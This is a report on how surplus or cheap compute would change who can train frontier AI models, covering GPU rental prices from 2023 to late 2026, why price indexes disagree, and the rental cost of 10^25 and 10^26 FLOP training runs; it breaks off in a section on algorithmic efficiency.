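# How surplus or cheap compute would change who can train frontier AI models

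## What surplus compute is and why it matters who has it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Since about 2010, developers have made their models more capable in large part by using more compute, and their spending on it has grown too. Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Few organizations can afford to spend that much.

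A surplus of compute would bring the cost down. It might come from chipmakers producing more GPUs than anyone needs, or from AI companies losing their customers and funding. This became a practical question in late 2026, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" after years of buyers queuing for chips. It is unclear whether a surplus would lead more organizations to train powerful models, or whether the organizations that already do so would just train bigger ones.

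### Training runs and the GPUs behind them

Current AI models are neural networks, which use a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. To train a network, a program passes examples from a huge body of data through it, measures the error in the output, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this until the developer stops it. This whole process is called a training run. Researchers measure its size in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the total depends mainly on how many parameters the network has and how much data passes through it. A frontier-scale run is as large as those used to train the newest leading models.

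Large training runs need thousands of GPUs because a single one would take centuries. The H100 and H200, data-center GPUs from the market leader Nvidia, each perform about 4 × 10^14 operations per second in a typical training run. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take one GPU 2.5 × 10^10 seconds, or about 800 years. Ten thousand GPUs could finish it in a month. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take the same ten thousand almost ten months, and thirty thousand a little over three. Nvidia's later B200 and B300 are faster, which reduces these numbers, but large runs still need thousands of GPUs.

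The GPUs also have to work as one machine. Each handles part of the data or of the neural network, and they must keep exchanging results so that they all use the same parameters. The investment firm Activant Capital points out that an ordinary data-center network, designed for traffic between servers and the outside world, becomes a bottleneck that leaves expensive GPUs idle. Training therefore requires a cluster, a set of GPUs with links between them (the interconnect) fast enough for them to work on one model together.

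Running a finished model for its users is called inference. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but there are so many answers that inference used most AI compute by 2024, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). GPUs can generally handle both training and inference, so capacity built for chatbots could in principle be used to train a model.

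Some AI developers, including Google, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX, own their GPUs. According to its share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX trains its own Grok 5 model in its Colossus II data center while renting capacity there and in the older Colossus to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Most developers rent GPUs from either hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) or neoclouds (smaller firms that mainly rent out GPUs, often bought with debt). Contrary Research notes that hyperscalers prefer campuses of 100 megawatts or more and have little interest in small pockets of spare power at industrial sites.

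Compute rental terms vary widely. Anthropic's contracts with its cloud suppliers run from one to 20 years. Those with Microsoft, Google and Amazon require it to pay minimum sums "regardless of actual usage", according to the company's prospectus, quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). By contrast, either Anthropic or SpaceX can end their contracts on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in early 2027. The shortest rentals are by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one GPU for one hour.

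Anthropic told investors that the $5.0 billion of compute it took on short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026 cost significantly more than comparable capacity on multi-year contracts, as Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). One would expect that premium in a market with little spare compute.

### What counts as surplus

Surplus compute is working capacity that its holder is trying to rent out or sell but cannot at the price similar capacity fetches elsewhere. The holder may own the GPUs or be a tenant with the right to sublet them.

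A surplus in this sense tends not to last, because holders who cannot find a buyer lower the price until the unsold capacity sells as cheap compute. The surplus persists only where holders refuse to lower the price, or where no one will pay even enough to cover the electricity and staff. The low price matters as much as the earlier surplus in determining who can train a model.

Better chips also make compute cheaper. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that the GPU performance a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. These gains last and reach anyone who buys new hardware, whereas a surplus is a stock of existing machines that belongs to particular owners and can be gone within months. Better chips alone have also done little to let more developers train frontier models. The compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months over the same period, or fourfold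 a year, while a dollar bought only about 30 to 40 percent more each year. Spending on the largest runs must therefore have grown close to threefold a year.

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a given capability requires, but not the price of each operation. Anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost, and a thousand developers can use it at once. But a GPU running one developer's job is unavailable to everyone else, so it matters who has compute in a way that it doesn't for ideas.

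Idle hardware causes more confusion than either of these. A chip without power computes nothing, so it adds nothing to surplus compute. In October 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke of possibly having "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", a remark included in the investor Tunguz's collection of quotations about shortages. Microsoft was short of buildings with electricity and cooling ready for use. The owner of an unpowered chip could sell it to someone with spare power, but if nobody has any, there is a glut of chips and a shortage of compute at the same time. Likewise, the unsold servers of late 2026 are surplus compute only to the extent that a buyer could have switched them on. Unpowered chips still matter, because they may all reach the market together once the power arrives.

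A cluster that a developer has reserved but leaves idle between two training runs is usable, but it isn't on the market. The developer may be keeping it because finding another would take months, or because the contract requires payment either way. Plenty of hardware sits idle like this. TechRadar's *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* describes companies that bought far more capacity than they could use while AI startups were unable to get any. The provider counts a reserved cluster as sold. It becomes surplus when the developer tries to sublet it and finds no one who will take it at the market rate.

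That may have begun to happen on a small scale. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers believe some startups rented too many servers and are now quietly trying to offload them. If new tenants take the servers promptly, though, the capacity has only changed hands.

SpaceX rented Colossus 1, its older site, to Anthropic in mid-2026. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX could not make the site work for Grok after running into delays on the connections to its other data centers and mismatches between chips. The site was never surplus, because Anthropic had a good use for it even though SpaceX did not. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has since warned engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offense because Anthropic and Google would pay for every one of them, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting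 AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The remaining case is a cluster that is on offer but has no tenant. It is surplus if the owner is asking the going rate, but if the owner is asking double that, it is just overpriced. Real cases are less clear. According to *AI* (Parekh 2026), a newsletter post that relays findings from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, Anthropic decided in November 2026 not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, against a market rate of $6.53. The discount suggests that SpaceX did not expect the market rate to hold for 50,000 GPUs at once. If tenants sign at $5, the price will have fallen but there will be no surplus.

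It also matters which kind of compute is in surplus. In mid-2026 Amazon's cloud arm raised its reservation prices by 20 percent while Meta and SpaceX were renting out servers, which suggests a shortage and a surplus at the same time. The newsletter ARPU explains this by arguing that AI compute is divided into separate markets, including ones for training and inference, and that spare capacity in one does not relieve a shortage in another. A claim of surplus therefore reveals little about training unless it specifies the type of chip, the location and the cluster size.

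### Too many chips or too few customers

The price of compute can fall because supply has outpaced growing demand or because demand has collapsed. The same GPUs go to different buyers in each case.

In a supply-led surplus, manufacturers and data-center builders add capacity faster than customers can use it, even though the customers' own business stays healthy. Forecasts for 2027 are consistent with such a surplus. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026, according to Parekh, that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027. New American rules that bar Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers may push more capacity onto the US market. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA's $500 Billion AI Financing Plan* covers a warning about idle GPUs from David Sacks, a member of the US president's science and technology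 council, who was referring to this kind of overbuilding.

A demand-led surplus starts when customers buy less AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases and owes much of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Yet about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. If enough of them did, Anthropic would have to rent out the GPUs it could no longer use while its rivals were trying to do the same.

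The difference affects how much compute a buyer can afford, which is its budget divided by the price. Suppose a GPU-hour costs $5. A young company with $100 million for a training run can buy 20 million GPU-hours. If a large supply of new chips halves the price and the company's budget stays the same, it can buy 40 million. But if the price halves because investors have pulled out of AI, and the company can now raise only $30 million, it can buy 12 million, fewer than before the price fell. A demand-led surplus therefore favors buyers whose money does not come from the AI boom, such as governments or companies with large profits from other businesses.

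One kind of surplus can also turn into the other. Neoclouds carry heavy debts, and if an oversupply of chips pushes rents too low to cover their payments, lenders may pull back from the whole industry, shrinking the budgets of AI startups as well.

The compute market's softening in late 2026 looks mostly due to growing supply rather than falling demand. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, and the GPUs it is giving up are an older model. As recently as mid-2026, brokers told Contrary Research that demand exceeded supply fifty to one. That ratio is surely imprecise, but it would be hard to explain if customers were lacking. The main hint of weaker demand is the startups trying to offload servers.

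### Why it matters who has it

Access to compute largely determines who trains frontier AI models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, the share produced by academic laboratories fell from around 65 percent in the early 2010s to about 10 percent in the early 2020s. The largest language-type model led by an academic team, a protein model trained on a national laboratory's supercomputers, used less than one percent of the compute of industry's largest.

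Money is only part of the explanation. Besiroglu and colleagues also cite universities' shortage of engineers who can keep a large cluster running and academics' preference for more varied questions. Free GPUs would not change either factor, but an organization that cannot pay for a cluster is stopped before these factors matter.

Cheaper compute lets more actors afford to train a model of a given capability, which researchers call the access effect. But it also lets every actor, including the richest, train a better model for the same money, which is the performance effect. A surplus held by a hyperscaler with its own AI laboratory may never reach outsiders, since the company can use the spare GPUs for its own next model.

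Governments also care who has compute, because they can monitor and control it. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute suits this purpose better than data or algorithms. Large clusters are hard to hide, since 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, officials can count chips and rate their performance, and very few companies make the advanced ones. Export controls and laws with training-compute thresholds both rely on these features.

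A glut of compute would give data center owners less reason to turn away customers they have doubts about. Unrented data centers would be as easy to find as full ones, and their owners could still refuse access, but refusing would lose them money. In 2024, companies with budgets in the billions were waiting months or years for large orders of compute, so a provider could turn away a doubtful customer and rent to the next in line. A provider with empty racks and loans to repay would give up rent each time it did this.

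## The price of renting a GPU from 2023 to 2026

The GPU rental market has gone through one glut and one shortage, and a second glut may have begun in November 2026. Renting an H100 cost about $8 per GPU-hour at the height of demand in 2023 and about $2 in late 2024. One-year contracts kept getting cheaper until October 2025, then rose quickly in price, and by March 2026 there was almost nothing left to rent. These swings give some idea of how long a surplus lasts and who can use it before it ends.

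### The fall from $8 to $2

The H100 reached data centers in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, and providers at first charged about $4.70 per GPU-hour. Startups were racing to train a model they could show investors before their next funding round, and they bid the price above $8. By early 2024, several providers were asking about $2.85. By August 2024, bidders at auction could rent a small batch of H100s for a few days or weeks at $1 to $2 per GPU-hour.

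*$2 H100s*, by Eugene Cheah, attributes the fall mostly to a change in what customers wanted. Cheah knew the market as a buyer because he cofounded Featherless.AI, which runs open-weight models for its customers. In 2023 providers had pushed startups into contracts of three to five years at more than $4, with at least half of the money up front. Startups that finished training their models, or gave up on them, still held clusters they had already paid for. They undercut the providers because any rent was better than none. By late 2024 seven resale markets were offering H100s below $2.

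Many startups had given up on training because Meta and others were giving away models good enough for most business uses. Fine-tuning such a model for a particular task usually takes one to four servers of eight GPUs each, whereas training even a small model from scratch takes 16 or more. Investors also lost interest in new companies that wanted to build base models, the general models that others fine-tune. Cheah, a buyer himself, guessed that fewer than 50 teams in the world were in the market for 16 or more servers at any time, and that more than 50 clusters of that size existed. Supply was also growing, as GPUs that customers had ordered in 2023 arrived months late and the largest developers moved out of rented clusters into their own.

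H100s became cheap to rent partly because fewer companies wanted to train models. Most of the new demand that Cheah saw at the lower prices was for inference and fine-tuning, and hardly anyone was founding a company to build base models.

The drop from $8 to $2 also overstates what a company planning a long training run would have saved. Both prices are for short rentals, with the $8 price from a moment of panic and the $2 price from resale markets. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* separates one-year contracts from a composite of many sellers' current prices. In the table, the one-year column covers the middle half of the deals and assumes the customer prepays a quarter of the price.

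| Period | H100, composite | H100, one-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

The midpoint of the one-year range fell by only about a third, from roughly $3 in late 2023 to roughly $2 in late 2024. It took most of another year to reach its low of $1.70.

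At that price it made little sense to buy a new H100 and rent it out. Cheah estimated that installing one cost at least $50,000, which comes to $1.14 per hour over five years of uninterrupted use. Rents normally fall as a chip ages, so Cheah calculated that an owner had to charge at least $1.65 per hour at first to avoid a loss. In October 2025 a quarter of one-year contracts were priced at $1.45 or less.

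### The rebound

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 percent in five months, to $2.35 an hour in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to keep falling, because Nvidia's new Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300) did the same work at a much lower cost.

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to both demand and supply. Demand grew as many companies adopted open-weight models. It then grew further with image and video generation and with AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps and use far more compute than chatbots. On the supply side, contract prices for some memory chips were heading toward four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some data-center operators postponed or canceled new clusters.

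Cheah predicted in 2024 that cheap H100s would speed up the adoption of open-weight models. SemiAnalysis names that adoption as one of the first signs of the rebound, so the low prices may have helped cause the rebound.

By March, SemiAnalysis found it nearly impossible to rent H100s, H200s or B200s for any length of time. Half the providers it asked for 64 of the older GPUs had sold out. Customers were renewing some H100 contracts at the same rates they had signed two or three years before, and customers renting by the hour would not give up their GPUs. A few tenants divided their clusters and sublet the parts.

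The shortage continued into the autumn, with a pause in June. The B200 reached a record $6.11 per GPU-hour on May 30, according to an index of completed rentals from Ornn, a trading platform for compute. The price then slipped, and traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that it would reach a new high, according to TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落* (2026). By September 7 the B200 was at $6.75. The H100, by then four years old, had risen 22 percent in a month to $3.28. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) attributes the jump to a shortage of newer chips, which sent buyers back to the H100.

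### Signs of a new surplus

In the last week of November 2026, SemiAnalysis told its clients that it was starting to see a broader cooldown in rents. Its first example, Parekh reports, was SpaceX, which had cut its price for small Blackwell clusters from $15–$15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–$12, about what Anthropic and Google pay for much larger ones. Small customers had been paying extra because they could not find GPUs elsewhere.

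The cut looks less dramatic beside market prices, because SpaceX had been charging small customers well above them and came down to roughly their level. Ornn's index that week had the B200 at $9.07 and the B300 at $10.87, according to a Chinese report reposted by SpaceX资讯 (*SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, 2026). Musk said that the cuts applied to deployments of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer, and that some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026).

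The 50,000 H200s that SpaceX is offering to new tenants for early 2027 are a better test. If they work as a single cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. But they may not become available. Early in November, Anthropic executives told analysts that its agreement with SpaceX would not run past the middle of 2027. Musk first replied that SpaceX would be glad to have the capacity back. A few days later, he said Anthropic had told him it would very likely keep renting, and on a much larger scale. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) contrasts these statements with SemiAnalysis's finding that Anthropic may let the H200 lease end.

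Both accounts could be true, since Anthropic could hand back old chips and rent more new ones. But Musk has a reason to play down any loss of customers. SpaceX earns more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen reports, and Anthropic's payments alone are due to reach $3.1 billion a month in December 2026.

Other sellers are also looking for customers. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) reports several findings by The Information. A well-known AI startup has begun to resell spare capacity, although it takes in tens of millions of dollars a month. One broker expects more developers to rent out their clusters between training runs. Server makers have cut prices and shortened delivery times to sell their unsold stock. Prices have fallen most for long leases, some by 30 to 40 percent within a few weeks.

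Prices for completed rentals fell less, and some soon rose again. In the table below, the September and November 23 figures are Ornn's, and the peaks are calculated from the percentage falls reported since. The last column comes from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which does not name its index, though its prices are close to Ornn's.

| GPU | September 7 | Autumn peak | About November 23 | November 28 |
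|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.28 | – | – | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.56 | about $7.80 | $6.53 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $6.75 | about $9.95 | $9.07 | $9.52 |
| B300 | – | about $14.30 | $10.87 | $10.85 |

One week's rise proves little, because the market is volatile and the H100's rental price had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within 30 days in late summer. The B300's price has fallen furthest and has not recovered. EconoTimes suggests that buyers may expect more B300s soon, which would fit a surplus caused by growing supply.

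The H200 costs more than twice as much as the H100, even though the two do arithmetic at about the same speed. The H200 has more memory, which helps in running large models for many users at once. If customers are paying for that memory, the autumn shortage was mainly of inference capacity, and a developer who only needs arithmetic for training may do better with the H100.

### Why price indexes disagree

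No exchange records every GPU rental, so each price index is an estimate from part of the market. Some indexes use advertised prices, which can be far from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of completed neocloud rentals was $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices vary even more between sellers. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) lists July prices for the same chip from $1.38 on small marketplaces to $12.29 at a hyperscaler. An average of such prices depends heavily on how many sellers of each kind it includes. Silicon Data (2025), whose daily H100 index draws on 3.5 million prices from rental platforms, adjusts for differences in how sellers configure their machines.

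Advertised prices also lag behind demand. SemiAnalysis explains that a provider usually sets one hourly rate and changes it only when too many or too few of its GPUs are in use, so GPUs can sell out or sit idle for a while before the price moves. This is probably the main reason the composite in the first table stayed near $2.80 from October 2025 to March 2026, while the price of one-year contracts rose almost 40 percent. The composite alone therefore didn't reveal the shortage. For hourly rentals, the share of GPUs in use is a better guide to demand than the price.

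The length of the contract matters even more. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares how much data-center operators earn per megawatt of capacity in a year. CoreWeave, a large neocloud, reported about $40 million on contracts of three to six months. Five-year contracts at other companies paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis equates 50 megawatts with about 24,000 GPUs in Nvidia's latest Blackwell racks. At that ratio, the short contracts cost about $9.50 per GPU-hour and the five-year ones roughly $2.30 to $4.45. The conversion is rough because the contracts cover different hardware and were not all signed under the same market conditions.

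A customer who signs a five-year lease in effect pays the average rent that both sides expect over the term, less a discount for giving the provider a steady income to borrow against. The low five-year prices therefore suggest that buyers and sellers already expected rents to fall. Such expectations also help to reconcile the reports from late 2026. If customers think GPUs will be plentiful in 2027, they will refuse to pay a high rate for the next three years even while they still pay it for next week, so long leases can lose a third of their price while hourly rents hold steady.

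Finally, the indexes cover different sellers. SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers more weight in its composite than neoclouds and marketplaces, while the $2.74 index covers only neoclouds. A startup that sublets its cluster through a broker may not appear in either. SemiAnalysis also rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step, and fills short gaps in a seller's data with the last accepted price. Both rules keep out errors but could also delay the first signs of a real price collapse.

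The reports of distress in late 2026 mostly concern long leases and private resale, which the published price indexes cover least well. Steady indexes are therefore weak evidence against a surplus. Brokers' reports are not much stronger evidence for one, because a few eager sellers can give the impression of more spare capacity than they hold.

### How long compute stays cheap

Compute became cheap in 2024 and 2025, but the low prices did not last. For about a year, until late January 2026, a one-year H100 contract typically cost less than $2 per GPU-hour. A developer who already had the staff, data and money could have trained a model in that time, but not one who needed two years to assemble them.

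Developers who signed contracts when prices were near their lowest kept the low price for longer. A company that took a one-year contract at $1.70 in October 2025 kept paying that rate through the whole shortage, while companies that rented by the hour could find no GPUs in the spring. Even a brief surplus can therefore support a long project if the developer can commit money while it lasts. This favors established organizations over newcomers who rent a little at a time.

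One cycle is not enough to predict the next, and people who extrapolated from current prices were wrong. In its 2023 marketing, Nvidia assumed a price of $4 per GPU-hour for four years, but the price fell below that in under 18 months. In 2025, shortly before prices rebounded, most observers expected a steep and lasting decline. The Kalshi traders' doubts in June 2026 lasted a few months at most.

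The next decline could last longer. JPMorgan expects AI chip shipments in 2027 to be more than double those of 2025, and server makers, which raised prices a year ago, are now cutting them. AI companies are also earning less for each unit of work. B200 rents rose 48 percent between late August and late November 2026, as Parekh notes, while Anthropic's prices per token (a unit of text about one word long) fell 49 percent. More efficient software can cover some of that gap but is unlikely to keep up with this pace for long.

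Demand may be weakening too. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that businesses are using much more AI, but their spending on it is growing much more slowly than before. An economist at Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, told Phillips that the heaviest users are slowing down the most. If that continues, weak demand could replace excess supply as the main cause of a surplus.

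Rents could also fall a long way before operators would stop building. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that building a data center costs $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt per year when spread over five years. By the conversion above, that is about $2 to $2.70 per GPU-hour, excluding electricity and staff. Short-term Blackwell rents could halve and still cover that cost.

Rental prices have barely come down so far. After falling in November, the B200's price was still almost 50% above its May record. Even at SpaceX's reduced price of $5, an H200 would cost about three times as much to rent as an H100 did on a one-year contract in October 2025, and the two chips train models at about the same speed.

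## What a frontier-scale training run costs at different GPU prices

At late November 2026 prices, renting enough H100s for a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost about $21 million, and a 10^26 FLOP run would cost about $207 million. Many organizations that have never trained a frontier model could afford either sum, but it would cover only one successful run. Developers spend far more on experiments and on serving their users, so their savings if rental prices halved would depend mostly on those other costs.

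### The rent for one run

The rent for a training run is the number of GPU-hours it takes, multiplied by the price of each:

cost = (total FLOP ÷ useful FLOP per GPU-hour) × price per GPU-hour

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use this formula to estimate what AI companies paid to train their models.

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second. No training run reaches that rate, because the GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. A run's utilization is the share of the maximum it achieves, and 40 percent is good for a large run. At 40 percent utilization, an H100 delivers 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600, or about 1.42 × 10^18, useful operations per hour.

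A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million GPU-hours, and a run of 10^26 takes 70 million. To finish in 90 days, the smaller run needs about 3,250 H100s and the larger one 32,500.

| Price per H100-hour | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (one-year contract, October 2025) | $12 million | $119 million |
| $2.00 | $14 million | $140 million |
| $2.95 (late November 2026) | $21 million | $207 million |
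| $4.00 | $28 million | $281 million |
| $8.00 (the 2023 peak) | $56 million | $562 million |

The choice of price index alone can change the estimated cost of a training run by tens of millions of dollars. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $192 million at the mid-October price that EconoTimes gave for completed H100 rentals, and $248 million at the advertised price, which was based on only 36 listings.

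Utilization matters as much as price. A team that pays $2 an hour for GPUs and gets 20 percent utilization spends as much to train a model as a team that pays $4 and gets 40 percent. Denain and Wu assume only 15 to 35 percent for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that has the same top speed but slower memory and slower links between GPUs. A buyer who gets cheap but badly connected GPUs in a surplus could easily lose the whole discount to low utilization.

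Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent. The B200's top speed is about 2,250 trillion operations per second, 2.3 times that of the H100, and the B300 is no faster at the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here. The next table uses November 28 rental prices from EconoTimes and again assumes 40 percent utilization.

| GPU | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | GPUs needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
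| H100 | $2.95 | $207 million | 32,500 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $483 million | 32,500 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $294 million | 14,300 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $335 million | 14,300 |

Of these GPUs, the four-year-old H100 was the cheapest per FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would have cost $29 million on B200s, 40 percent more than on H100s. B200 spot rents rose 28 percent between May and November, according to Silicon Data figures in TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, so the same B200 run would have cost about a fifth less in May.

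These rents are all market averages, though, so a developer may not find 32,500 connected H100s at $2.95. The only large enough cluster with a known asking price is SpaceX's 50,000 H200s. At about $5 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP there would cost $351 million.

### Costs beyond the final run

Before the final training run, which produces the finished model, a developer tests ideas in smaller runs, generates artificial training data, and trains models it never releases. Some runs fail. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies. OpenAI's figures are for 2024. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai come from their share prospectuses and cover 12 months ending in 2025.

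| Company | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The shares are rough estimates. For OpenAI, the research group Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents shown to investors. These put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute as spent in 2024. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on it that year, final runs took 12 percent of the total rather than 9.6 percent. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent.

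All three companies spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs, despite the huge difference in their budgets. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can learn which methods work from publications, rumors and the leaders' own models. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. Three companies are too few to settle how much a follower saves.

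The cost of reinforcement learning is easy to underestimate because it can take a larger share of a run's rent than of its FLOP. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. During reinforcement learning, the second stage, it attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training program adjusts it toward the attempts that succeeded. Producing those attempts is inference, which leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu assume that this stage uses 5 to 20 percent of that capacity in one part of their article and 1 to 10 percent in another. At 10 percent utilization, each operation costs four times as much as at 40 percent, so a developer that devotes a fifth of a run's FLOP to reinforcement learning may spend half of the run's rent on it.

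The formula also omits staff and data, whose costs don't fall when GPU rents do. Data may deserve a larger share of the budget than one might expect. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public datasets and training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer datasets cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for the newer methods.

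Finally, developers have to pay to serve the model, and OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on this in 2024, almost four times as much as on its final training runs. Serving costs also affect how developers train. A small model trained on more data can match a larger one, and although it takes more compute to train, it is cheaper to run for each user. Patel and Han report that some frontier models are trained on up to 100 times the amount of data that would make the best use of training compute. A developer that expected few users could spend less on training and reach the same quality with a larger model and less data.

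In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which came to $5.6 million at an assumed $2 per hour. Many commentators mistook the cost of this training run for the whole cost of developing a model that rivaled the best American ones. The confusion contributed to investors' worries that AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on one day in January 2025. Critics called the $5.6 million figure misleading, and chip-industry analysts estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs.

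Both figures could be right. DeepSeek's report stated that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments, and the $500 million bought machines that the company could use for years and for many models. The smaller figure is also consistent with the formula. V3's size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the reported GPU-hours would supply if the H800s ran at a third of their 16-bit speed. If DeepSeek's final run took the same share of R&D compute as the other three companies' final runs did, the compute to develop V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

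### What recent models cost to train

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, was probably among the most expensive models to train up to that time. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours and $390 million. GPT-4.5's successor, GPT-5, used less training compute, according to another Epoch AI analysis.

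Public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have also typically been too high, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026). He wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*.

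A run of that size would cost at most $207 million on rented H100s at 40 percent utilization. If the whole run had 10 percent utilization, as some reinforcement learning does, it would cost about $830 million. Anthropic also uses Google's and Amazon's chips, so its actual costs will differ. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Even the higher estimate for one run is about 8 percent of that quarter's spending.

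Kaplan was describing most models, so the largest may have used more compute. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, suspects that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, did, and considers 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. That much compute would cost about $620 million at the H100's late-November price and 40 percent utilization.

Nesov's other estimates show that the cost of a training run depends on the precision of the arithmetic as well as the FLOP total. GPUs do arithmetic about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations in 8 bits, which would have taken about 50,000 H100s. After Kaplan's article, Nesov considered a quarter as many operations but assumed 16-bit arithmetic, so the number of GPUs fell only by half, to 25,000.

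### Cheaper GPUs and better algorithms

A developer can also save money by using fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year.

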